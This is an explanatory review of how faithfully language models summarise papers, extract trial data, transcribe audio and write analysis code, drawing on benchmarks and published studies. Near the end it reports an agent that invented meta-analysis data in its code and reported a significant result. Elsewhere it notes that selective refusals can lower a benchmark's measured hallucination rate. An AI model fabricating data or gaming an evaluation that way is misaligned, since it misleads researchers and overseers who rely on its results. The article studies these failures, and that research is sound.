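On 6 July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted *Curiouser and curiouser: Meningeal lymphoid structures in the aging brain*, a commentary by Iftach Shaked and a co-author that it had published on 29 September 2025. According to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese account of the retraction, the editors had noticed citations that they could not verify. Most of the commentary's dozen or so references were missing from public databases. The two scientists acknowledged that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to convert PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result before submitting.

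They had also used generative AI to make the commentary's first figure. This broke a separate PNAS rule, which forbids image-generating tools unless the software is the subject of the research. The journal holds authors responsible for checking anything such tools generate, in both commentaries and research papers.

The request to Copilot involved more than putting a list into another layout, the kind of "data plumbing" that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend. PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, identifies each paper by a number that doesn't contain the title, author or journal, so those have to be looked up. A faulty lookup would normally have returned real papers, even if they were the wrong ones. References that match no record suggest that Copilot generated them, either because it could not search PubMed or because it did not use what it found.

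A model without a lookup has to guess, as it does with birthdays. Each number belongs to one record among tens of millions, and almost no pattern links the number to the title. Unless the training text happened to contain that pairing, the model cannot distinguish the right reference from a plausible fake, and Kalai and colleagues' bound applies almost in full. The only correct answer available to the model was "I can't tell from the number."

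Models can also invent identifiers for sources. In *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, an opinion piece for Wikipedia's newspaper The Signpost, Polygnotus (2026) complains that ChatGPT adds PubMed identifiers to encyclopedia articles because it has learned that good articles have them. The numbers work as links, but they lead to unrelated papers. An article about a fish, for instance, cites a 1975 paper on lorazepam and sexual disorders. An invented number is in one way worse than an invented title, because a program that checks only whether the link works will accept it.

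The same gap exists when a model is asked to check references. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*, an author says he asked ChatGPT to make sure a reference list had no mistakes, and that it caused problems instead. He was defending a paper under scrutiny, so his account deserves some caution, but it is plausible because a model cannot confirm a reference from its wording alone. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimate that there were 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025.

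Other requests that sound like changes of format also depend on facts from elsewhere:

| Request | What the input lacks | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn PubMed identifiers into references | Authors, title, journal and year | PubMed |
| Write out the abbreviations in a clinic's notes | Whether "MS" means multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis | The clinic's own list |
| Convert mg/L to mmol/L | The molar mass of the substance | A chemical handbook |
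| Replace "last Tuesday" with a date | The day someone wrote the note | The file's records |

The case in the third row may be the most deceptive. A model has seen the molar mass of glucose many times, so it will probably convert a glucose reading correctly. A user who has watched this work ten times has little reason to expect an error with an obscure metabolite, whose molar mass the model may have to guess.

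In each case, someone can give the model the missing facts first. If a program fetches the PubMed records and passes them to the model, formatting them really is a transformation task, and the user can compare the result with the records.

### Inputs that never arrive

The gap is largest when the whole source is missing because an upload failed, a scanned PDF contains no readable text, or the user forgot to attach the image. If the request is "summarise the attached paper on sleep and memory", the model then has only the topic to work from, and it can write a sensible summary of a paper that doesn't exist. The speech-to-text program in Buenos Aires did something similar when it transcribed noise from the coffee breaks.

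Models can also add facts when the input leaves information out. Lamba and colleagues mention that GPT-3, an early model, responded to incomplete clinical prompts with fluent, fabricated prescriptions. Prescriptions have a standard form, with a drug, a dose and a frequency, and a model that has learned this form can fill in each part even if the prompt doesn't supply it.

When a file is missing, "There is no attachment" is a valid response, and a model needs no rare knowledge to recognise that, so the missing file does not force it into error the way an unknown birthday does. The problem is again what training rewards. If a test of chart reading offers four options and one of the charts fails to load, a guess earns a quarter of a point on average, while pointing out the missing chart earns nothing. A developer can correct this by including prompts with the input removed and giving credit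 only for pointing out the omission.

Users can check fairly easily whether the model received the whole document. Before sending the text extracted from a file, they can use a script to confirm that it is about as long as expected. Without a script, they can ask the model for the document's exact last sentence and compare it with the original. This catches a failed or incomplete upload, but not a scrambled table in the middle of the document.

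## How faithful are summaries and rewritten scientific texts?

A language model could, in principle, rewrite a text without error. Published error rates range from under 1% to over 70%. Differences between models explain only part of that range. Much of the rest comes from which texts the models had to summarise and what the graders counted as an error.

### Short articles and long ones

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a widely used set of hallucination rates. It gives each model an article and asks for a summary. A detector called HHEM then scores the summary from 0 to 1 for agreement with the article, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a failing summary counts the same whether it has one invented detail or ten.

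The first version of this test used 1,000 articles, most of them short. A copy of the results kept by Ecosyste.ms shows the best models at between 0.6% and 0.8% in August 2025. So many models were bunched near the top that the test could no longer separate them, and in November 2025 Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles cover law, medicine, finance, science and other fields, and some run to 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a page from a chip manual that explains which pins control how the device starts up.

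The rates rose sharply. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, failed on 3.3% of the new articles. Several models that reason before answering did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each failed on more than 10%.

The models had not deteriorated in three months. Vectara found higher failure rates for longer articles and for complex ones. Length matters partly because small error rates per claim add up over a long summary, and the prompt allows a summary up to a fifth as long as the article, which for the longest articles means 6,400 tokens. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries had 30 claims each and its errors were independent, a failure rate of 13.6% would mean that about one claim in 200 was wrong. That is a low error rate per claim, but a scientist who wants to use a summary still has to check whether it contains an error.

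It is less obvious why reasoning models did badly. A long chain of reasoning can drift from the source, as in the example of the cracked samples from batch B. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer", but a model trained to work things out may infer a third statement from two in the article. Some sentences that HHEM flagged may therefore be correct deductions, and the published rate counts these together with invented claims.

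Refusals also affect the hallucination rate, because the prompt lets a model decline an article that it cannot summarise and the rate excludes those articles. Vectara limited its list of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time, but a model that declined the hardest 5% of articles could still lower its rate by up to about five percentage points.

These models are a year old, and newer ones may well have lower rates. The effects of length and difficulty are more likely to persist.

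The grounding part of Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark tests whether an answer keeps to a document supplied in the prompt. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 69.6% on it, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%. On factual questions with no document and no search, Claude scored only 30.6%, while Gemini scored 76.4%, higher than its grounding score. The two parts use different questions, so Gemini's result does not show that a document made its answers less accurate. It does suggest that supplying the facts doesn't necessarily make a task easy.

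### How the grader affects the rate

A program usually does the grading in such tests, because reading thousands of summaries against their sources would take people too long. The program's own mistakes then enter the result. If a model makes an error in a share $e$ of its summaries, and the grader has a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the measured rate is

$$r = e\,d + (1-e)\,f$$

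Suppose a model errs in 2% of summaries, and the grader finds 80% of those but also flags 5% of the faithful ones. The measured error rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of the flagged summaries are faithful. A grader that finds only 40% of the errors and flags 1% of the faithful summaries would measure a rate of 1.8%, which is almost correct, even though it misses most of the errors and more than half of its flags are wrong. A plausible error rate is therefore weak evidence that the grader can judge any particular summary.

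In the old results, the HHEM detector flagged only 0.6% of the best model's summaries, so it cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6% of that model's faithful ones. That limit applies to short articles. On a long chip manual, the detector has more text to compare and may raise more false alarms, so some of the jump in November 2025 could come from the detector rather than the models.

Programs easily find obvious errors, and detectors disagree mostly about subtle ones. When two detectors disagree about whether a summary is faithful, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on those cases is 50%, the same as chance. Someone has to read the article to find out which one is right.

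*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a method in which people first mark the hallucinations in various models' summaries of an article. A model judge then receives those marked examples when it grades a new summary of the same article. If earlier models confused two dates, for instance, the examples include that error. The judge's verdicts were notably closer to human ones than those of existing automatic methods. The method suits a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but it is of little use to a scientist with a new paper, because nobody has marked any summaries of it yet.

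The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, well above the best rates on the old leaderboard.

Even graders who read perfectly would disagree about whether some statements are errors. Suppose a clinic's notes list metformin among a patient's medicines, and the summary describes the patient as diabetic. Most doctors would make the same inference and usually be right, but metformin is also prescribed for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the conclusion does not follow from the notes. A strict grader would count an error, while a lenient one would accept the summary as useful. The strict grader has the stronger argument when the task is to transform a text, because the user compares the output with the notes and will not find diabetes there. But if the notes gave a weight of 80 kg in March and 74 kg in June, "lost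 6 kg" would follow from them, and a grader who rejected it would be too strict.

Most of these rates also don't count omissions. A grader who asks whether the article supports each sentence of a summary will pass a summary that never mentions the side effects. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a test of models that turn scientific papers into policy briefs, reports that leading models compressed complex methods and findings into vague statements of topic. Such statements are hard to mark as unfaithful, but they tell a policymaker very little. The same models also sometimes padded their briefs with stock explanations that were not in the paper.

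### Conclusions that grow broader

A summary can get every name and number right and still claim more than the study found. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries from four older models, chosen in January 2024, and six newer ones, tested in March 2025. The source texts were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles on clinical studies.

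Two experts read each text and looked for three kinds of broad claim. The first is the generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "75%" to limit it, such as "parental warmth is protective". The second is a result in the present tense, such as "the drug reduces pain", which describes patients generally and not just the group in which "the drug reduced pain". The third is a recommendation, such as "doctors should prescribe" in place of "patients benefited". A text with at least one of these counted as generalised. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

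The published conclusion of one trial was that once-weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety, which the original conclusion did not mention.

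Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. On the medical abstracts, Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B contained generalised conclusions more often than the originals, by 26 to 73 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. For Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points and was not significant for any of them.

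These figures understate the problem for the worst models. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a generalised conclusion, so a model could introduce one only when summarising the other 80. Given a simple request for a summary, Llama 3.3 did so for 71 of the 80, ChatGPT-4o for 48, DeepSeek for 29 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 22.

FaithJudge tested roughly the same versions of four of these models, and its results look quite different:

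| Model | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge | Medical abstracts newly generalised, Peters and Chin-Yee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 11.9% | 26 of 100 |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% | 48 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% | 22 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | 71 of 100 |

Three of the models have hallucination rates within a percentage point of one another, but Llama broadened more than three times as many conclusions as Claude. A model with a low hallucination rate can therefore still broaden a paper's findings. Automatic graders may miss this kind of error. In *Sci2Pol*, models asked to verify claims against a paper often marked partly supported or overstated claims as fully supported.

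Nearly all of the older models' net increase in generalised conclusions came from medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense. Subtracting the medical abstracts from the full set of 200 leaves 100 from general science journals such as *Nature*. Of these, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 88 of the corresponding summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 by GPT-4 Turbo, 86 by Claude 2 and 83 by Llama 2. The models seem to have made medical findings read more like those in other sciences. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts, so those models' high rates may not apply to other fields such as physics.

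### Asking for accuracy

Many users presumably tell models to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request. With that instruction, the increase in generalised conclusions over the original abstracts rose from 26 to 67 percentage points for DeepSeek and from 45 to 60 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

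They suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but warn against taking the comparison with people too far. Another possibility is that the prompt produces longer summaries, which give the model more chances to make a broad claim, and one such claim is enough for a summary to count as generalised. Neither explanation accounts for Claude 3.5. The evidence for the overall effect is also moderate, with a p-value of 0.02 against a threshold of 0.025, and it comes from only one wording of the instruction. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* quotes an outside expert, Rollwage, who thought that more work on the prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The experiment does show that summaries still need checking when the prompt asks for accuracy.

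Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, worked better. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable word, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Perhaps the most probable wording was usually close to the source's, and picking words more randomly led to broader claims. People using a chatbot's website often cannot change this setting.

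Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers have their systems add an instruction to report results in the past tense. This would be easy to try, but it would treat only one of the three symptoms. For example, "Dulaglutide was safe and effective" is in the past tense but still claims more than the trial's authors did.

### Do people do better?

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 clinical articles with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The models' summaries generalised significantly more often than the articles, and their odds of doing so were 4.85 times those of the human summaries.

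The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of rates. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it. If 30 of 100 human summaries had a generalised conclusion, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which corresponds to about 68 summaries in 100, so the models would generalise a little over twice as often as the experts. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of rates grows when the rates are high. Llama 3.3's odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but it produced 89 generalised summaries compared with 20 generalised originals, about four and a half times as many.

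Results also depend on the model, so a single figure for "language models" is of little use to someone choosing between them. Compared with the human summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's odds ratio was about 2 when the team ran it without the chat interface, while DeepSeek's was about 29. This comparison also included ChatGPT-4o but no version of Claude, the family that had done best on the abstracts.

The human writers were also unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office, which gains from attention, might exaggerate much more than an expert writing for other experts. The 88 generalised abstracts from general science journals suggest that scientists exaggerate too, although the evidence may have supported some of those conclusions. This doesn't make the models' summaries more faithful, but a scientist who stops using a model and relies on a press release instead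 may gain nothing.

### Is a broader claim an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, disputes what the study measured. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and scientists routinely go well beyond them in the discussion section. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so on this view many of the supposed errors are appropriate interpretations. Grawitch accepts that the models changed the wording but thinks the study has no principled way to tell an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

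The examples partly bear this out. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That counts as an overgeneralisation, but few cardiologists would object. Another abstract reported that a procedure on the deep veins of the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". An operation can be performed successfully without helping the patient, so this change could matter to someone deciding on surgery. The study counts the two cases equally, so its percentages cannot show how many changes would mislead anyone.

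The point about abstracts applies less to the full articles, because the models received the whole paper and the researchers compared their summaries with both the paper and the human summaries in *Journal Watch*. The odds ratio was higher against the papers (6.72) than against the human summaries.

The objection also depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks what a study might mean wants interpretation and may welcome a cautious extension of its findings. Mittelstadt and colleagues' argument for using models safely, however, holds only if the output adds nothing to the input. If a summary changes "was" to "is", the user can no longer assume that it is true because the source is. Someone with the paper and knowledge of the subject has to decide whether the broader claim is justified.

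In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether the change of wording affects readers. They showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each finding applied and how credible it was. Laypeople rated the generics as more widely applicable and more credible than most groups of scientists did.

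A scientist who checks a model's summary against its source may not notice that it leaves out the limits of a finding. When the summary reads "statins reduce the risk", the scientist may supply those limits from memory and judge the sentence acceptable. A reader who then takes the sentence to cover nearly everyone believes something the source does not support.

Peters and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 runs each. They had predicted that laypeople would rate generics highest, but the models rated them higher still. The team does not treat the models' answers as beliefs. The answers fit the earlier results, because a model that rates a generic such as "statins reduce the risk" as strong and credible may also tend to use that form when it writes.

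### Newer models and many sources

Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their sample generalised more than the older ones, but all of those models are now old. Grawitch tested ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Peters and Chin-Yee's article, using the three prompts from their study, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, one article is far too little to show that the problem has gone. The article is also about overgeneralising, which may have made the models more careful.

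*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides more substantial evidence on 2026 models, though for a harder task. Seven systems had to answer research questions by reading many documents and writing a report with citations. The paper measured "smoothing", meaning conclusions more decisive than the cited documents justify.

Their method takes the main conclusions from a report and runs two model-based searches through the documents it cites. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the findings by topic, and a model judge then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means severe smoothing. The scores give some idea of how serious the errors are, which a single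 hallucination rate does not. The table shows the lowest and highest shares across four sets of questions.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
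| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The order of the models has changed again. Claude was the most cautious family in 2025 but is in the middle here, and Gemini, which had the lowest rates on both FaithJudge and the new Vectara articles, is last. The tests used different Gemini systems and different tasks. A scientist who picks a model for its rank on one of these lists has little reason to expect the same rank in other work.

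These percentages are weaker evidence about the restricted use that Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend, because the systems chose their own sources and drew conclusions from them, which goes well beyond changing the form of supplied facts. The method may also be severe, since a program that searches many papers for objections will usually find some. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the two GPT systems, so the program had more text in which to find objections. But when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those with more documents had hardly any more smoothing, so the number of documents probably explains only a little of the difference between Gemini and the GPT systems.

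Singha Roy and colleagues report that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. However, Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and still had some of the lowest smoothing rates, so other factors must matter too.

In one of their examples, a report concluded that generating images as sequences of tokens looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One cited paper supports this, since people preferred images from its token-based system, Emu3, to those from a Stable Diffusion model. But a table in the same paper shows that Emu3 scored lower on an automatic test, and other cited papers report that the older approach remains competitive. An ordinary citation check could miss this kind of error, because a reader who stopped at the first result would have approved the claim.

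## How accurate are models at extracting data, transcribing and writing code?

The number of deaths in a trial has one right value that anyone with the paper can look up, whereas graders can disagree about whether a summary is faithful. Restricting models to verified inputs should therefore work best for copying such numbers, transcribing recordings and writing code for a defined calculation. Models are now about as accurate as people at data extraction, the most studied of these tasks. However, many of their errors look exactly like correct answers, and checking them against the source misses some.

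### Models and people on the same papers

Researchers writing a systematic review collect the studies on a question and copy the same details from each one, such as the treatment, the number of patients and the deaths in each group. They often combine the numbers statistically in a meta-analysis, so a copying error can change the conclusion.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of filling in these tables during six real reviews. Either a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, or people did all the work. Adjudicators assessed the entries without knowing which method had produced them. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, Claude with a human checker was right 91.0% of the time and people alone 89.0%. Major errors affected 2.5% and 2.7% of items, respectively. The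 assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

The 9% of items that were wrong were still wrong after the check, so Claude's own error rate was presumably higher. Most of these errors were missing values. When the assisted method did enter a value, it was right 99.2% of the time. This pattern makes sense if the checker mainly looked up the table's entries in the paper, which would catch wrong numbers but not values missing from the table. To find those, the checker would have to search the paper for them.

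*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a bigger advantage for the model. Its automated workflow, otto-SR, extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, against 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The researchers' error rate of about 20% isn't unusual. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a review that found typical error rates of 15% to over 40% when a single person extracts the data.

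Some of these "errors" are disagreements about definitions. In that paper, two trained people labeled each article and an expert settled their disagreements. About a third of the "data sharing" labels still had to be corrected after an audit, largely because people had differed over what counted as sharing data.

The answer key can also be wrong. Romanov and colleagues had seven models extract data from 18 laboratory papers, some from the 1980s, on how strongly calcium binds to a heart muscle protein. They scored the results against a dataset experts compiled by hand. On a few entries, almost every model disagreed with the dataset, and the models were right. The experts had used a wrong conversion factor, written 25 °C where the paper gave room temperature, and attached magnesium concentrations to the wrong measurements.

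### Missing, misplaced and invented values

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) separated these kinds of error. They gave three models from 2024 the PDFs of 36 studies on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The models had to extract 14 background items from each study, such as its design and patients, as well as outcomes such as deaths. The team compared their answers with data that at least two people had extracted, and corrected that data whenever it found a mistake.

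The models got 82% to 92% of the background items right, but only 28% to 81% of the outcomes. The scoring exaggerates this gap, because a background item counted as correct if about 80% of its content was right, while an outcome needed the right numbers.

In the first session, with a plain prompt, the three models together had 624 outcome values to fill in. They left out 224 that were in the papers, got 17 wrong and made up 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 136 of the omissions. Its accuracy on outcomes averaged 27.8% over three sessions, and rose to 63.0% when it was also asked to look for problems in its answer and improve it.

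The models are old, but other studies also find more omissions than inventions. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the information models extracted was mostly right, but they consistently left out key information. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers about cancer papers without inventing or distorting anything, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted something seven times. Zero such errors in 75 answers is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

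When a model omits a value, the reader sees a blank but can't tell whether the model missed the value or the paper never gave it. A real number in the wrong place is harder to spot. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes a case from SELECT2, a trial of surgery to remove blood clots after a stroke. The reviewers wanted deaths within 90 days, but OpenHands, an AI agent, entered deaths during the hospital stay. *MetaRigor* also describes a cruder error by a different program, which reported that 58 patients in the treated group of another stroke trial died or needed constant care, when the correct number was 36.

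Romanov and colleagues' results suggest that finding a number is often easier for models than identifying what it describes. GPT-5.5 got 99.5% of the binding strengths right, but the seven models together identified the protein preparation that each measurement came from in only 80.7% of cases. An accurately extracted value for purified protein is still an error if it ends up in the row for intact muscle fibre.

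### Which fields fail?

The fields that models get right are usually those that papers state once and in a standard way. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, a model made no mistakes with the country of each study or the participants' height and weight, but its accuracy was only 57.6% for the time between catching COVID-19 and joining the study. One paper might count from the first symptoms and another from a positive test, so someone has to decide which interval to record. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a study of reviews in health economics, 25% of the extracted costs were incorrect, compared with 9% of the patient characteristics.

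The hardest papers in Romanov and colleagues' test combined several problems. Some required a calculation because no table gave the binding strength directly. Others measured it by two methods, or gave the correct value in the text and contradictory ones in the tables. Two papers existed only as scanned images, and the software that converted them to text garbled the exponents. If $10^6$ becomes $10^5$, the binding strength is wrong by a factor of ten. On one of these papers, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%, although Opus had the better overall average.

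Accuracy also depends on the prompt. When GPT-5.5 used a prompt it had written itself instead of the experts' prompt, its accuracy on eight of the papers fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Across the models, accuracy fell most in identifying how the experimenters had made the measurement, by an average of 27.5 percentage points.

A headline accuracy figure is therefore almost meaningless without the list of fields the model extracted. One study of infectious-disease reviews reported 100% accuracy. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, object that the model only had to extract items such as the theme, time and place, which a reader could find in the abstract, and no quantitative results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, GPT 5.2 matched the reference exactly on 46.5% of items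 and Gemini 3 Pro on 56.4%. Those items were more complex, and exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

### Reading charts and scanned tables

Many results appear only in a figure, and older papers may exist only as scans. The model then has to read an image, and even the newest models read images less reliably than text.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got between 96% and 98% right. The team estimated that these five models would, on average, get all four variants in a group right on each of four tries (16 correct answers) 86% of the time.

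If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so asking again hardly helped.

Consistent errors weaken the popular safeguard of extracting each value several times and comparing the answers. *A Multi-Agent Human-LLM Collaborative Framework for Closed-Loop Scientific Literature Summarization* (Jacobson, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that discards answers that come up only once or twice, sends those with middling agreement to a person, and mostly accepts the rest. That should catch random slips. In Romanov and colleagues' study, 19.2% of items were right in some runs and wrong in others. But 4.4%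 were wrong in all five runs, and if a model misreads a chart the same way each time, the wrong value will look well confirmed. Jacobson and colleagues avoided the problem with charts by giving their system only the text of the papers, so it missed any data that appeared only in figures.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, partly because 58% of the questions came with an image. The two most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Reading a bar chart takes the same skills, because the reader has to line up the top of a bar with a scale and count the gridlines. In 40% of the cases the team examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A similar slip in reading a scanned table could put a plausible-looking value from the row above into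 the data.

Letting the models reason for longer barely improved how consistently they read images. It raised the share of groups they got entirely right by 5 percentage points for charts and 2 for counting objects, compared with 28.5 for following strict instructions about text. Reasoning can correct calculation errors but not recover details that the model misread at the start.

These rates don't apply directly to the figures in a journal. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, and just 28 of the 544 were about charts. They also allowed no tools, whereas in practice a model might enlarge part of a figure or measure it with a program. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test, of 2,876 visual questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy. It seems sensible to take numbers from a data file or text table where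 one exists, and to have a person check any value a model reads from a chart.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

To check a transcript, someone has to listen to the recording again. The best-known evidence that models invent text when transcribing concerns Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were nowhere in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up facts about people. The problem was worse for speakers who paused for longer, as people with aphasia, a language disorder, often do.

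An average of 1% would be tolerable for many purposes if the errors were random, but they can bias a comparison between groups if they aren't. For example, a psychologist might compare how patients with aphasia and healthy volunteers describe a picture. The patients pause more, so the software invents more sentences in their transcripts, and the psychologist could mistake the resulting difference for a finding. The transcripts don't show where the pauses were, but the psychologist could find the problem by listening to the recordings, starting with the longest silences.

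These tests used a 2023 version of Whisper, and newer systems may invent much less text. A laboratory can easily check its own software by having it transcribe a few minutes of near-silence from its recordings.

### Code that fails and code that runs

When a model writes code, its least dangerous mistake is usually calling a function that does not exist, as ChatGPT often did in Kabir and colleagues' test, because the program stops with an error message when it reaches that line. A made-up package (a bundle of ready-made code to download) normally fails to install, unless someone has published a package under the invented name, which they might do to spread harmful software.

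Code that runs and computes the wrong quantity is much harder to notice. Suppose a meta-analysis needs the effect of a painkiller in units of the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

The two groups of 25 patients differ by 5 points on a pain scale. The "± 2" after each average in the paper is unlabeled, but it is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{25}$ times larger, or 10, so the standardized effect is 0.5. If the model's code treats the 2 as the standard deviation, it calculates an effect of 2.5, which is five times too large. The code runs without a warning, and running it again produces the same answer.

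*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an AI agent needed average weight gains from several studies for a meta-analysis. The tables in one source were unreadable images, and the tool that fetched the page returned a message that it could not make up the numbers. The agent then made them up in its analysis code. It assumed a typical weight gain for the untreated group, derived values for the other groups from fragmentary descriptions, and ran a standard statistical analysis on these numbers. It reported a significant negative effect at the highest dose mentioned (p = 0.047).

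The paper describes this kind of fabrication as rare, and some of the agent's other numbers were genuine. The agent had left comments in the script describing the values as a reconstruction, so anyone who opened the script could see the problem, but a reader who saw only the effect sizes and p-values would have no reason to suspect it. Data values typed directly into a script are suspicious because analysis code normally reads them from a file.

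Despite these risks, having a model write a program is often better than having it do the calculation itself. Kelly and colleagues looked at 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one. A program doesn't make that mistake, and someone who has checked it once can use it again on new data.

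The figures below come from different models and count different things, so they cannot rank the tasks by difficulty.

| Task | Error rate | Typical error | Visible in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial data, after a human check | 9% of items (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Missing value | Partly, as a blank that could also mean "not reported" |
| Measurements from laboratory papers | 4% of items for GPT-5.5 (Romanov and colleagues) | Right number, wrong experimental conditions | No |
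| Easy questions, many with images | 2–4% of single tries for the five best models (Kelly and colleagues) | Wrong position or count | No |
| Transcription | About 1% of transcriptions by Whisper (Koenecke and colleagues) | Invented sentence | No |
| Programming questions | 52% of answers by ChatGPT in 2023 (Kabir and colleagues) | Invented function or wrong calculation | Invented functions usually, when the code runs; wrong calculations no |

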